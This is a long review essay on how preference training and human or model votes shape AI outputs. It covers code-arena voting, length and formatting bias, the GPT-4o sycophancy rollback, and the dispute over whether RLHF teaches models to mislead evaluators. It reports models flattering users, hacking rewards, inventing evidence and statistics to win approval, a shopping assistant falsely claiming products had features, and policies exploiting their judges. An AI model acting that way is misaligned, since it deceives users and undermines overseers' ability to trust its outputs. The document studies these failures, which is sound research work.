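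A model's votes would be more uniform than the experts', but not necessarily meaningful. Mokhova and colleagues asked 13 models to choose between two descriptions, such as "minimal commenting" and "extensive commenting", and then between programs that matched them. gpt-5-mini, a small version of GPT-5, chose the program that matched its preferred description only 25% of the time, which is worse than chance. Several other models appeared consistent only because they kept choosing the option in the same position, and they switched to the other program when the researchers swapped the order.

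### What changes when people can run the program

*BigCodeArena* (Zhuo, Jin and colleagues, 2025) describes a voting site that runs the code. A user makes a request, two anonymous models each write a program, and the site shows both results side by side. The user can click through a web page, play a game, edit the code or read the error messages before voting. The site waits for both programs to finish so that the faster model gets no advantage. In five months it collected more than 14,000 conversations, of which 4,731 included a vote, at least two requests and code that had run.

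One of the researchers' examples is a request for a photo gallery website. Both models wrote code that looked reasonable as text, but only one produced a working, attractive grid of pictures. In another example, a user who asked for an event planner cared about both function and looks, but checked function first. The user tested whether the form accepted a date, a time and a link, and once it worked, complained that the page looked boring and asked for emojis and brighter colours.

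These examples show how running the code can change a vote, but Zhuo and colleagues do not measure how often it does. That would require people to judge the same pairs with and without the results. To check whether the votes were careless, they had two experienced programmers run the code from 470 of the conversations and cast their own votes, with up to ten minutes for each. One programmer agreed with the original votes 80.4% of the time and the other 86.0%, while the two agreed with each other 83.2% of the time. The programmers therefore agreed with the original voters about as often as they agreed with each other.

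The votes may still not have measured correctness. The site's ranking of models had a correlation of 0.68 with Arena's coding votes, where people see the code as text, but only 0.43 with BigCodeBench, which uses unit tests. If running the code made people vote largely on whether it worked, one might expect the site's ranking to match BigCodeBench more closely than Arena. The comparison is rough, since the site ranked only ten models and BigCodeBench covers only Python.

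The effect of execution is easier to see in automated judges, because the researchers gave them the same pairs twice, first with only the code and then with the results of running it as well, such as error messages and screenshots. With the results, agreement with the human votes rose for 13 of 15 judges. GPT-4o went from 54.6% to 63.8%, and the best judge, Qwen2.5-VL-72B, went from 58.7% to 66.2%. The other two judges, both versions of InternVL3, got worse, with the larger one falling from 57.3% to 46.8%.

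Across the seven commercial judges, the average gain was about 15 percentage points for diagrams, 9 for problem solving and 5 for web pages. Web pages may have gained least because the judges saw only a screenshot of the page as it first loaded and couldn't test whether its buttons worked.

Human voters can try out the programs they judge, but they usually do so only briefly. Of 5,557 recorded interactions with running programs, 72% lasted 30 seconds or less and only 5.5% lasted more than two minutes. The developers who judged correctness so well for Liu, Nguyen and colleagues took almost seven minutes per pair. In half a minute, a voter can notice a blank page or a button that doesn't work, but can rarely find out what happens when two people book the same seat.

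### Votes on web pages

Looks should matter more for web pages than for other code, because voters see the design immediately and may never see the logic. *WebViSE* (2026) adds visual-design guidance to website generators. Four evaluators compared sites made from the same instructions with and without this guidance. They preferred the sites made with it for every generator tested, by 12 to 34 percentage points, even though they were told not to favour a site just for having more animation. Better design wins votes, but the two sites in a pair could also differ in how well they worked.

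Other comparisons suggest that voters do care about function when they can see it. *CriterAlign* (2026) instructs an automated judge to weigh visual correctness and interactivity most heavily in web tasks, on the grounds that people put these above code structure and efficiency. Interactivity depends partly on function, since a menu that doesn't open isn't interactive. People would have to read the code to find the qualities they give less weight. *ArtifactsBench* (2025) ranks the model o3-mini slightly higher than human voters do, and attributes this to strengths that voters may undervalue, such as robustness and ease of extension. This is weak evidence, since the difference is small and involves only one model.

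Liu, Zou and colleagues tried to predict such votes with an automated tester. A software agent explores each web application, tracking which code has run so it can find parts it has missed. Model judges then score the application's looks, its usability and the share of the user's requirements it meets. The combined score matched human preferences in 85.3% of 197 comparisons, but this doesn't show how much each measure mattered to the voters. None of the 17 models they tested was best on all three measures, so even among strong models, better looks don't always come with better function.

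Researchers can also tell raters what to check first. In *WebCoder* (2026), professional annotators with web development experience compared pages from a model trained to write web pages with pages from four other models. They had to check each requirement, including whether the functions worked, before considering looks. A page that failed to start lost automatically, even if its code was elegant.

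A rule like that makes raters' preferences depend on whether the code works, but only as far as they can see. The same limit applies to the other votes on code. Raters are most likely to favour the working program when they can run both and see the broken one fail. If a program looks right and fails only on an unusual input, a rater who never tries that input may well choose it for its looks.

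## Does preference training make chatbots more accurate or only more agreeable to read?

A chatbot's answer is harder to test than a program. Someone who asks why the Roman Republic fell can't run the reply to see whether it works, so they judge it almost entirely by reading it. Training on such judgments has made answers longer and more heavily formatted, and sometimes more likely to agree with a user who is wrong. It has improved factual accuracy in some cases and reduced it in others.

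### Length and formatting

In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) measured how much of the improvement in reward came from answer length. They took supervised fine-tuned versions of Llama-7B, a small open model, and trained them with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm for RLHF. They used three sets of preference data: human choices between answers to general questions, upvotes on technical questions, and conversations with machine-made preferences.

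| Preferences | Tokens per answer, before → after | Share of reward gain not due to length | Win rate over starting model | Win rate with a length-only reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General questions | 100 → 230 | 2% | 58% | 56% |
| Technical questions | 203 → 257 | 53% | 58% | 59% |
| Conversations | 59 → 94 | 27% | 63% | 64% |

The researchers calculated the middle column by sorting answers into bands 20 tokens wide and comparing rewards within each band. For general questions, the average reward rose by 0.82 overall but by only 0.02 among answers of similar length, so nearly all of the gain came from writing longer answers. The technical answers were already close to the length limit, so there was less to gain from making them longer.

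For the last column, they replaced the reward model with a formula that looked only at length:

reward = 1 − |length / target length − 1|

Training on this formula won about as many comparisons as training on learned preferences. The judges were language models simulating human raters, and they may have favoured long answers themselves. But length can't be the whole explanation. On general questions, picking the longest of eight answers from the starting model gave answers that averaged 141 tokens and won 48% of comparisons, while the model trained on the length formula averaged 118 tokens and won 56%. Singhal and colleagues suspect that the KL penalty discouraged padding and repetition, so the model had to lengthen its answers by describing things more fully.

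Much of the extra length seems to have been unnecessary. When the researchers rescaled the rewards during training, answers to general questions averaged 128 tokens instead of 230, and the judges still preferred them to the longer ones 49% of the time. Win rates like these don't measure whether the answers were true.

Human voters also tend to pick longer answers, though less strongly than a model judge does. *From Lists to Emojis* (Zhang, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) examined about 50,000 votes from Arena. The winning answers averaged 192 words and the losing ones 160. In a separate collection judged by GPT-4, the averages were 325 and 239.

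Zhang and colleagues then used DPO with four different reward models to train Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which already used a lot of bold text and lists. All four resulting models used both more often. One of the reward models had learned from data with every bold or list example removed, so filtering the data was not enough to prevent the increase.

These habits begin before preference training. *The Last Fingerprint* (Freeburg, 2026) reports 28 Markdown elements, such as headings and bullet points, in ten essays from the base version of Llama 3.1 8B, which had no instruction or preference training. Later training can also remove a habit. The same base model used 0.49 em dashes per 1,000 words and Meta's finished version used none, while GPT-4.1 used 10.6. The samples are small, and the finished models differ from their base versions in more than preference training. Still, the variation suggests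 that a chatbot's style depends a good deal on what its developer rewarded.

### Taking style out of a leaderboard

If voters reward length and formatting, a model can climb a leaderboard by writing longer, tidier answers. Arena's operators tried to measure this effect in LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024). They already used the Bradley–Terry formula to turn votes into one strength score per model. They then added terms for the differences in style between the two answers:

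P(A beats B) = sigmoid(strength of A − strength of B + γ₁ × length difference + γ₂ × list difference + …)

Each difference is A's count minus B's, divided by their sum and then normalised. An extra 20 tokens therefore matters a lot between answers of 20 and 40 tokens and very little between answers of 500 and 520. The regression estimates the model strengths and the γ coefficients together from the same votes. If longer answers tend to win regardless of which model wrote them, the length coefficient accounts for that advantage, so it no longer raises a wordy model's strength score.

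Length had by far the largest coefficient, at 0.249, compared with 0.031 for lists, 0.024 for headings and 0.019 for bold text. An increase of one unit on the normalised length scale raises a 50% win rate to about 56%. That advantage is modest in a single vote, but it was enough to move some models many places in the ranking.

| Model | Original rank | Controlling for length | Controlling for formatting | Controlling for both | Hard prompts, original → both |
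|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o (latest) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 → 1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 | 2 → 1 |
| GPT-4o mini | 6 | 8 | 11 | 11 | 4 → 11 |
| Grok-2 mini | 6 | 15 | 15 | 18 | 5 → 13 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 14 | 8 | 10 | 14 → 7 |

Three models start in sixth place because models with similar scores share a rank. Two small models, GPT-4o mini and Grok-2 mini, owed much of their position to style. Claude 3 Opus ranked lower because of its style, and its plain formatting seems to have hurt it more than its short answers did. But ChatGPT-4o stayed first and the two leading Gemini models stayed second, so the votes reflected something besides length and layout.

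The adjustment can also go too far. LMSYS gives the example of a reasoning question, where working through the steps makes an answer longer and probably better. The regression would attribute some of that improvement to length, making the model's adjusted score too low. Even the adjusted score doesn't measure accuracy, because a voter may still prefer an answer for its warmth or its jokes.

LMArena also tested tone in April 2025, in *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* A language model sorted answers into five categories, from very negative to very positive. Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time and negative ones 78% of the time. These raw win rates partly reflect which models write cheerfully. In a regression that controls for model strength and other style features, the coefficient was only 0.029 for a very positive tone and −0.043 for a negative one, compared with 0.238 for length.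 Emojis made almost no difference.

Very negative answers narrowly beat neutral ones, at 54%. One of LMArena's examples may help explain this. A user asked when Egypt was transported across the Golden Gate Bridge for the second time, and the chatbot replied that this had never happened and that the question was nonsense. The classifier labelled this blunt, correct answer very negative. Some voters evidently like being corrected, at least when the premise is absurd.

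### The Llama 4 dispute

Also in April 2025, Meta released Llama 4 Maverick, an open-weight model, and advertised a high Arena score that came from votes on a different version. Meta attributed the score of 1417 to "an experimental chat version" in its launch text, but the site's operators said it should have made it clearer that this was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". The software developer Simon Willison (2025) quotes both statements.

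The leaderboard's operators published more than 2,000 of the comparisons. In these, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025), the tuned version gave longer, more formatted answers with frequent emoticons. It ranked second on the ordinary leaderboard and fifth with style control. The standard version ranked 32nd when the operators added it.

The length and formatting controls therefore account for only a small part of the gap between the two versions. The rest could come from tone and other habits that the controls leave out, or from better content. Models ranked near each other also had similar scores, so a fairly small difference in score could lower a model's rank by many places. The votes show that people liked the tuned version much more, but not whether Meta's tuning made the model less accurate.

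heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* notes, despite its headline, that the site had no explicit rule against customised models and that Meta had labelled its entry "Experimental". But readers were not told that the result didn't apply to the model they could download. The site's operators changed their policies to prevent the same confusion.

Controlling for style has since become normal practice. By October 2026, Arena's text leaderboard did so by default, according to LLM Reference's *Chatbot Arena*. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) describes a rival leaderboard that adjusts for length, Markdown and loading time.

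Arena's operators have kept finding new biases. In May 2026, the *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026) reported two in votes from ordinary chats that had been partly converted into comparisons. Voters favoured the answer on the left and models from the same company as the model they had just been using. The operators added a term to the regression for each bias. They have also started to rely less on votes. A leaderboard for AI agents, launched in June 2026, uses signals such as whether users download the files an agent produces and how often they have to correct it. Another leaderboard, from October, tracks failures such as unauthorised actions and false reports that a task is finished.

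### Factual accuracy before and after

An early comparison from OpenAI found that preference training improved accuracy on one test and worsened it on another. *Aligning Language Models to Follow Instructions* (2022) introduced InstructGPT, a predecessor of ChatGPT, and compared supervised fine-tuning alone with supervised fine-tuning followed by preference training. Adding preference training raised the score on TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed to elicit common misconceptions, from about 21% to 41%. But on tasks where the model should have used only the information supplied, it also raised the rate at which the model made things up from about 8% to 17%.

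One possible explanation is that one kind of error is easier to spot than the other. A rater may well recognise a popular myth and vote against it, but to find an invented detail in a summary, the rater has to check the summary against the original text, which takes longer.

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) found that post-training barely changed the model's scores on the multiple-choice sections of a range of exams, which averaged 73.7% before and 74.0% after. Before post-training, the probability the model gave to an answer was a good guide to how often that answer was right, but afterwards it was much less reliable. Post-training included more than preference rewards, so they may not account for all of this decline in reliability.

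Lambert also reports opposite results for Tülu 3 and the early Qwen models. In Wen and colleagues' experiment on reading questions, approval rose without a matching rise in accuracy. The effect evidently depends on the data, the task and the reward, so it would be too strong to claim that preference training generally makes chatbots less accurate.

Win rates also don't establish accuracy. *Style Outweighs Substance* compared the preferences of language-model judges with results on SOS-Bench, a large collection of more concrete tests of alignment, and found no correlation between them. A model whose win rate with such a judge rises by ten points may have learned to give better answers or only answers that the judge prefers.

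### Agreeing with the user

Chatbots sometimes give a wrong answer when they could have given the right one. For example, a chatbot may agree with a user who writes that muscle turns into fat without exercise, though it would have denied this if asked neutrally. Researchers call this sycophancy, the tendency to endorse what a user believes even when it is false.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out when preference training makes it worse. They start from the exact solution to the RLHF objective, with its factor of e^(r/β) for each answer. Sorting the possible answers into those that agree with the user's mistake and those that correct it gives:

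odds of agreeing after training = odds before × (average e^(r/β) of agreeing answers / average e^(r/β) of correcting answers)

Suppose a model agrees with a mistake 20% of the time, every agreeing answer scores 1 point more than every correction, and β = 1. Training raises the odds of agreeing from 0.25 to about 0.68, so the model agrees about 40% of the time. If corrections scored 1 point more instead, agreement would fall to about 8%. If the starting model never agreed with the mistake, the trained model wouldn't either. Training is therefore much less likely to make a model agree with a mistake if the model already gives the correct fact consistently.

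When training is gentle, the direction depends only on which group has the higher average reward. Under stronger training, a few answers with very high rewards can dominate the averages in the formula and reverse the direction.

Shapira and colleagues tested how often publicly available reward models favour agreement. They took factual questions and added a mistaken belief, such as "I think the answer is Yes, but I'm really not sure". In other prompts, the user challenged the chatbot's first answer and asked whether it was sure. For each prompt, they generated 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that stuck to the facts, then scored them all with the reward models.

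The agreeing answers had the higher average score on roughly 30–40% of the prompts, and the share was similar for reward models with 0.4 billion, 3 billion and 7 billion parameters. Corrections scored higher on most prompts, so preference data contains information about errors, even when the error is the user's and they might not enjoy hearing about it.

The researchers next used best-of-n selection to test how optimising for these rewards affects a model's answers. Choosing from more candidates made the selected answer more sycophantic where the reward favoured agreement and less sycophantic where it favoured correction. The same method can therefore make a chatbot more truthful on some questions and less truthful on others.

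They also compared an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model before and after PPO. Across the full set of prompts, the model agreed with users' mistakes more often after PPO. This increase can't be inferred from the 30–40% figure, which alone might suggest a decrease. But the PPO model was a separate public release, and its training reward may have differed from the ones the researchers tested.

Two features of the experiment may have inflated the measured preference for agreement. First, the researchers used different instructions to produce the two groups of answers. For the agreeing group, they told the model to support the user, so those answers may also have sounded warmer or more assured. Second, some questions involve no false belief to correct, such as one about the chatbot's favourite colour in which the user suggests blue.

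The prompts could also make the problem look smaller than it is, because most contain a single mild suggestion, whereas a user in a long argument may push the same point for several turns. A chatbot that stays neutral when asked directly about a controversial subject can still gradually shift toward the user's view under repeated pressure.

Shapira and colleagues also suggest that it matters who rates the answers. Someone who wrote the question and holds the mistaken belief may vote for the answer that repeats it, while an independent rater has less reason to. They haven't tested this, but it would apply to Arena, where people judge answers to their own prompts, and to the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT.

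### The GPT-4o update

Those buttons played a part in the best-known case of sycophancy in a released product. In late April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reported that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI finished the rollout on a Friday, changed the model's standing instructions late on Sunday to limit the damage, and began restoring the previous version on Monday.

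OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes what the company believes caused the sycophancy. The update had added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. This data was reasonable to use, since a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, but users sometimes favour agreeable answers. OpenAI believes that the new reward, together with other changes, weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. The other changes included fresher data and better use of what ChatGPT remembers about a user. Each change had looked beneficial on its own.

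OpenAI calls this an early assessment and gives no results from training the model with and without the thumbs data. The account is therefore good evidence of what the company did and came to believe, but weaker evidence of how much that data contributed.

The failure of the tests is better documented. OpenAI's standard evaluations, which cover mathematics, coding and chat, generally looked good, and users in a small trial seemed to like the new model. No test in the launch process measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI launched it because the trial users had responded well. It later called this the wrong decision.

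The user trial was unlikely to catch the problem because it relied partly on thumbs ratings and side-by-side preferences. A model trained to earn more thumbs-up clicks would tend to do well in such a trial whether or not its answers had improved. After the rollback, OpenAI said it would add sycophancy tests to its launch process, give more weight to hands-on testing, and treat hallucination, deception and personality problems as reasons to block a launch, even when user trials look good.

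## Does training for approval make wrong answers more convincing?

A sycophantic chatbot repeats a mistake that its user already believes. Training for approval might also make a model better at persuading people of new mistakes. In the most cited direct test, by Wen and colleagues, evaluators accepted a model's wrong answers much more often after the model had this training. But other researchers later found that in the reading part of the experiment, the model had usually received too little of the text to answer the questions.

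### The experiment

For each reading question, the model had to choose between two answers and argue for its choice. One answer was right and the other was the wrong option that had attracted the most votes. For each programming problem, it had to write a Python program. The researchers started from 7-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2 and DeepSeek-Coder, fine-tuned them on examples, and then trained them with PPO on three rewards:

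- For reading, a task-specific reward model imitated people's verdicts on 8,525 answers with arguments.
- Also for reading, a general reward model learned from 38,716 Arena comparisons.
- For programming, a program earned the full reward if it passed the two simplest tests for its problem, meaning the tests that the most programs from the starting model could pass.

Wen and colleagues designed the programming reward by hand because they had too few human verdicts on programs to train a reward model. They considered it a fair substitute for human raters because it matched the raters' verdicts almost as closely as raters matched each other, and more closely than the full test suite did. But a program that handles only easy cases can earn as much reward as a correct one, so training did little to favour the correct program.

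Human evaluators then judged outputs for 250 questions per task, without knowing whether the model had written them before or after training. For the reading task, 35 freelancers, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, had three minutes per question and could consult the whole passage. For the programming task, 10 students with Python experience had ten minutes and could run the program on their own tests. The researchers had dismissed applicants who did badly or carelessly in a practice round, and they paid evaluators more for correct verdicts.

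| Training reward | Change in approval (points) | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong outputs approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific | +6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, Arena votes | +9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two simplest tests | +14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely changed in any of the three. The last column shows the false positive rate, which rose by about 24 points for reading and 18 for programming. This rate covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so differences in question difficulty can't explain the rise. The approval column includes both right and wrong outputs.

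Before the model was trained, evaluators on the reading task were already wrong more than 40% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Three minutes was evidently too short to check an argument against a passage of about 5,000 tokens. After the model was trained on the task-specific reward, the evaluators did worse than guessing.

The evaluators seem to have tried at least as hard after the model was trained as before. They used the full three minutes on reading questions both times, and on programs they spent slightly longer after training (558 seconds instead of 540) and wrote slightly more tests. Error rates rose for 71% to 90% of evaluators, depending on the reward, so the result doesn't come from a few gullible people. The programming result is statistically the weakest, with a p-value of 0.049 from only ten evaluators.

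### What made the wrong answers convincing

The model invented evidence both before and after training. Before training, the evidence was sometimes irrelevant or nonsensical, and some arguments began by defending one answer and ended by defending the other. After training, the evidence was more plausible and the arguments were more consistent. In one case, the model supported a wrong answer about academic publishing with made-up economic statistics, and the evaluator cited those statistics as the reason for agreeing.

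The programs became harder to read, with fewer helper functions and more tangled control flow. In one pair, the earlier program passed 58.3% of the official tests and the later one only 26.8%. Evaluators could easily find the error in the earlier program because it was in a small, separate function. They couldn't follow the later program, so they relied on their own tests, all of which it passed.

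Wen and colleagues also rewarded models for true correctness, using the known answers and full test suites. Correctness rose, approval rose only slightly or fell, and the false positive rate increased much less. This suggests that the imperfect rewards, not reinforcement learning in general, made wrong answers more convincing.

The team also tried to detect the wrong programs with a probe, a small classifier applied to a model's internal activity. A similar probe had almost perfectly detected flawed programs from a model deliberately trained to write them on a cue, but this one did little better than chance, possibly because the errors were ordinary mistakes and the models had no internal signal that the program was wrong.

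### The missing stories

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) set out to extend the reading experiment and first reran it with the published code and the Arena reward. As in the original, the reward rose during training while accuracy fell somewhat. But their trained models each gave one letter, either A or B, about 98% of the time. The starting model published with the code already answered B 88.5% of the time.

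The code turned out to cut each story to 482 tokens, about a tenth of the average length. Chandna and colleagues gave GPT-4o the full and shortened versions and asked whether the shortened one still had enough information to answer the question. For about 88% of the shortened training stories, GPT-4o's answer was no. Some of those answers could be wrong, but GPT-4o picked the right answer from the full story 95% of the time, so the estimate is probably close.

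The reward models scored each argument without the story, using only the question, the two answers and the argument itself, so they couldn't distinguish a real quotation from an invented one. A policy that mostly has to guess the answer can still get a higher reward by arguing better if the reward model can't check the guess.

Correctness barely changed in the original experiment, but the model had little accuracy to lose. Its accuracy went from roughly 52% to 50% on questions with two possible answers, so it was close to guessing both before and after training.

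Truncation affected the programming experiment less. A 384-token limit cut off roughly 30% of the problem descriptions. The programs had the same limit, so training may have rewarded dense code that fit within it, which is harder to check. The critics said they would be somewhat surprised if this explained most of the programming result.

### The repaired experiment

Chandna and colleagues then gave both the policy and the Arena-trained reward model the full story. They replaced Llama 2 with Llama 3.1, which could take longer inputs. They also had the policy reason before answering and instructed the reward model to distrust unverified quotations.

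This time accuracy rose along with the reward, from 49% to 72%. An appendix lists a rise from 36% to 70% for the training run. Since 36% is worse than guessing, some early answers were probably incomplete or unreadable, and part of the larger gain may come from the model learning to finish its answers. Even the smaller gain of 23 points reverses the original result.

They also ran the new model and instructions with the stories again shortened for the policy and hidden from the reward model. Accuracy stayed close to chance, which shows how much the full story mattered. But accuracy did not fall as it had in the first rerun, even though neither run provided the full stories.

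That result doesn't fit the critics' statement that the missing text was entirely responsible for the reward hacking. The choice of model or the instructions must have mattered too, but the critics didn't test those two changes separately. They also counted reward hacking only when the reward rose and accuracy fell. A model whose accuracy stays at chance could still be getting more persuasive, and only a test with human evaluators would show that.

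### The reply

The original researchers replied that the flaws in the reward models were deliberate. People with little time can't check every answer against a long article, so a reward model without access to the article imitates realistic weak supervision. They had not told the model to deceive anyone, nor had they trained it on examples of deception or explicitly rewarded deception. They added that common training software shortens long inputs, and that many companies can't afford to train on long ones.

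The argument about weak supervision has some merit, since hurried raters often can't check an answer against its source. But the study's evaluators had the passage and could look up a quotation, even in three minutes. In the earlier research that inspired the design, judges who couldn't read the story had other help, such as a tool that verified quotations. The reward models had neither the passage nor such help. A rater's lack of time also doesn't justify giving the policy only a tenth of the story. Few developers would knowingly train a model on questions it can't answer, although shortened inputs may be common.

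The paper also described its method as a "standard RLHF pipeline", and Chandna and colleagues object that it never mentioned the missing information. An appendix does list the reward model's inputs without the story, but it leaves the story out of the policy's inputs too, so readers couldn't tell from it what each model received.

Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human evaluation, the runs with the task-specific reward or the programming runs. Each repaired reading run took eight high-end processors about three days, and the team had a small academic budget. The task-specific reward model also did not have access to the story, so the same doubt applies to its results. The programming result is harder to dismiss, because that reward at least involved running the programs.

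The human results still show that people accepted more wrong answers after training. But for the reading task, they support only the conclusion that training for approval can make answers more persuasive without making them more accurate when neither the policy nor its judge can determine the correct answer. They don't show that ordinary preference training does this by default, and the repaired run suggests that a model with the information it needs may learn to answer correctly instead. The critics accept that rewarding approval creates an incentive to mislead, but they doubt that this experiment shows how strong the incentive is in practice.

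### When the model has the facts

No one seems to have directly repeated the human evaluation with full stories yet, but related experiments help distinguish cases where the policy lacks the facts from cases where the judge does. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) trained a shopping assistant that could always see the features of three products, while the customer had to ask about them. A language model played the customer and rated the assistant straight after the conversation.

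As training continued, satisfaction rose but the customer's true benefit fell below zero. The benefit was −1 for buying a product without the required feature, 0 for buying nothing, and up to 1 for buying a suitable product, depending on its price. In one example, the customer needed a screen with 8K resolution, and the assistant said two products had it when neither did. So a policy can learn to mislead even when it has the right answer, if its judge rates the response before finding out whether it was true.

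A study with 200 people compared this kind of assistant, trained on immediate ratings, with one trained on ratings given after a simulated outcome. Their first ratings were almost the same, at 3.74 and 3.69 out of 5. Once buyers learned whether the product met their needs, the first assistant's average fell to 2.65, while the second's was 3.71. Regret rates were 64% for the first and 23% for the second. The human study didn't include the assistant before either kind of training, so it doesn't show how much approval training added to the problem. On a general test of hallucination, training on immediate ratings lowered the average score only from 0.44 to 0.43, so most of the damage was limited to the shopping task.

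*Machine Bullshit* (2025) reports a similar pattern. After preference training, more than 80% of answers received the top satisfaction rating, but in a marketplace test the model made more unverified claims and more often used true statements to create a false impression (paltering).

*Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024) also used the QuALITY reading questions. The model read the full story and defended an assigned answer, which was right half the time. The judge, a fine-tuned version of GPT-4 Turbo, saw only the parts of the story that the model quoted. Training the model to persuade raised the judge's agreement with it from 36% to about 50% but did not make the judge more accurate, so agreement must have risen about as much for wrong answers as for right ones.

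The trained model used 70% fewer quotations, though this varied a lot, and mostly repeated those it did use. Its gains also carried over poorly to another judge, so it had partly learned the weaknesses of the judge it trained against. When two copies argued for opposite answers, training them to win made the judge 4 percentage points more accurate, and they quoted the story more. But unlike an ordinary chatbot, a model that has to defend an assigned answer can't improve by switching to the right one.

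Later experiments with AI judges suggest that a policy doesn't have to be stronger than its judge to exploit it. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026), an 8-billion-parameter Llama model trained for long enough found patterns that earned approval from much stronger judges, including GPT-4.1. Exploitation and accuracy can also rise together. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) describes an experiment in which debating models trained with a weaker judge got better at mathematics and also learned to exploit the judge. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) predicts that models will exploit the judge by default, even in debates, unless developers limit what the debaters can do.

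## Why do human comparisons say more about polish than about correctness?

Most raters want correct answers but can't always identify them, as was the case for programmers who compared ChatGPT's answers with those on Stack Overflow. A rater can tell almost immediately whether a picture of cats is attractive, but has to count the cats to know whether there are five. To check a date in a chatbot's answer, the rater has to know the date already or look it up. Any rater can therefore take polish into account, but their choice reflects correctness only if they notice the error.

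### What it takes to check an image, a program or a fact

People judge beauty quickly. In *Beauty at a glance*, Brielmann, Vale and Pelli (2017) showed 21 people images for between 1 and 30 seconds, including some that each person had chosen as "movingly beautiful". Participants reported about as much pleasure after one second as after thirty, and viewing time correlated only weakly (0.10) with whether they felt beauty. According to research summarised in *Aesthetic Evaluation of Digitally Reproduced Art Images*, website users judge a site's attractiveness within 50 milliseconds and stick to that judgement when they look for longer.

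Checks of correctness vary much more. *Modeling Image-Caption Rating from Comparative Judgments* (2026) timed people rating how well a caption fitted an image, and *PERSONAJUDGE* (2026) timed preferences about chatbot answers. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), Jain, Bridgers and colleagues had people use web searches to check single sentences written by Google's Gemini. *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (2025) had annotators compare long answers to deliberately difficult questions.

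| Task | Average time | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Rate how well a caption fits an image | about 10 seconds | *Modeling Image-Caption Rating from Comparative Judgments* |
| Give a preference about chatbot answers | just under 1 minute | *PERSONAJUDGE* |
| Check the facts in one sentence | 2.4 minutes | Jain and colleagues |
| Choose between two long answers to a difficult question | 7 minutes | *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* |
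| Decide which of two programs is correct | 7.8 minutes | Liu, Nguyen and colleagues |

People typically choose a favourite in less than half the time they need to check one sentence, and a chatbot's answer may contain dozens. The seven-minute comparisons are an exception, because those annotators had to read closely just to pick a favourite. Marking the good and bad passages as well added only 9% to their time.

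Employers don't always give raters enough time to check an answer. Workers who rated Bard, Google's earlier chatbot, sometimes had as little as three minutes per answer, according to a Bloomberg report relayed in Popular Science's *Google’s AI contractors say they are underpaid, overworked, and ‘scared’*. In December 2024, Google reportedly told contractors rating Gemini not to skip questions outside their expertise (Engadget, *Google accused of using novices to fact-check Gemini's AI answers*). A rater with no medical training can still judge whether a medical answer is clear, but may not be able to tell whether it is correct.

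People overlook errors even in images, which ought to be the easiest case because the error is often visible. *TangPoetryBench* (2026) tested generators that illustrate classical Chinese poems, and asked raters to flag pictures that contained the poem's own text. The raters flagged 33 pictures, of which only 21 contained the text, and missed another 20 that did.

People need the right knowledge to notice other image errors. Eldesokey, Ramazanova and colleagues (2026), in *Skill-Aligned Annotation for Reliable Evaluation in Text-to-Image Generation*, asked six annotators whether pictures showed the requested landmark, artistic style, character or product. All six had postgraduate degrees in computer vision or machine learning, but they answered "unsure" 63% of the time. When the researchers put three reference images beside each picture, the share of "unsure" answers fell to 2.5%.

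### Confident answers seem more accurate

An early study of chatbot ratings shows that style can affect even how people check for errors. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard*, collected 900 news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides, most of them written by language models. One group of crowdworkers scored the texts from 1 to 5 for overall quality, using whatever criteria they thought important. A different group checked the same texts for ten types of error. Refusing a reasonable request lowered the overall score most. Factual errors and misrepresenting information in the request lowered it much less.

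Hosking and colleagues then generated 1,500 new answers, using hidden instructions to make some authoritative and others cautious. A third group rated how assertive the answers sounded, and these ratings had a 0.68 correlation with overall quality scores. Good answers may also sound more confident, so this doesn't show that sounding confident raised the scores, and the researchers leave the direction of causation open.

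The error checks are stronger evidence. The researchers carefully checked 300 sampled answers themselves and compared their results with the crowdworkers'. The results exclude refusals.

| Instruction to the model | Factual errors reported by crowdworkers | Factual errors found by the researchers |
|---|---|---|
| be cautious | 7.1% of answers | 12.5% of answers |
| none | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| be authoritative | 2.2% | 24.6% |

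Crowdworkers reported the fewest errors in the authoritative answers, where the researchers found the most. The 300 answers covered five kinds of instruction, so each percentage in the last column is based on about 60 answers at most. The rise from 20.3% to 24.6% could easily be chance, but chance can't plausibly explain the gap between 2.2% and 24.6%. The researchers were testing their own hypothesis, so they were not neutral judges. Cautious answers also tended to be shorter, which gave them fewer opportunities for error.

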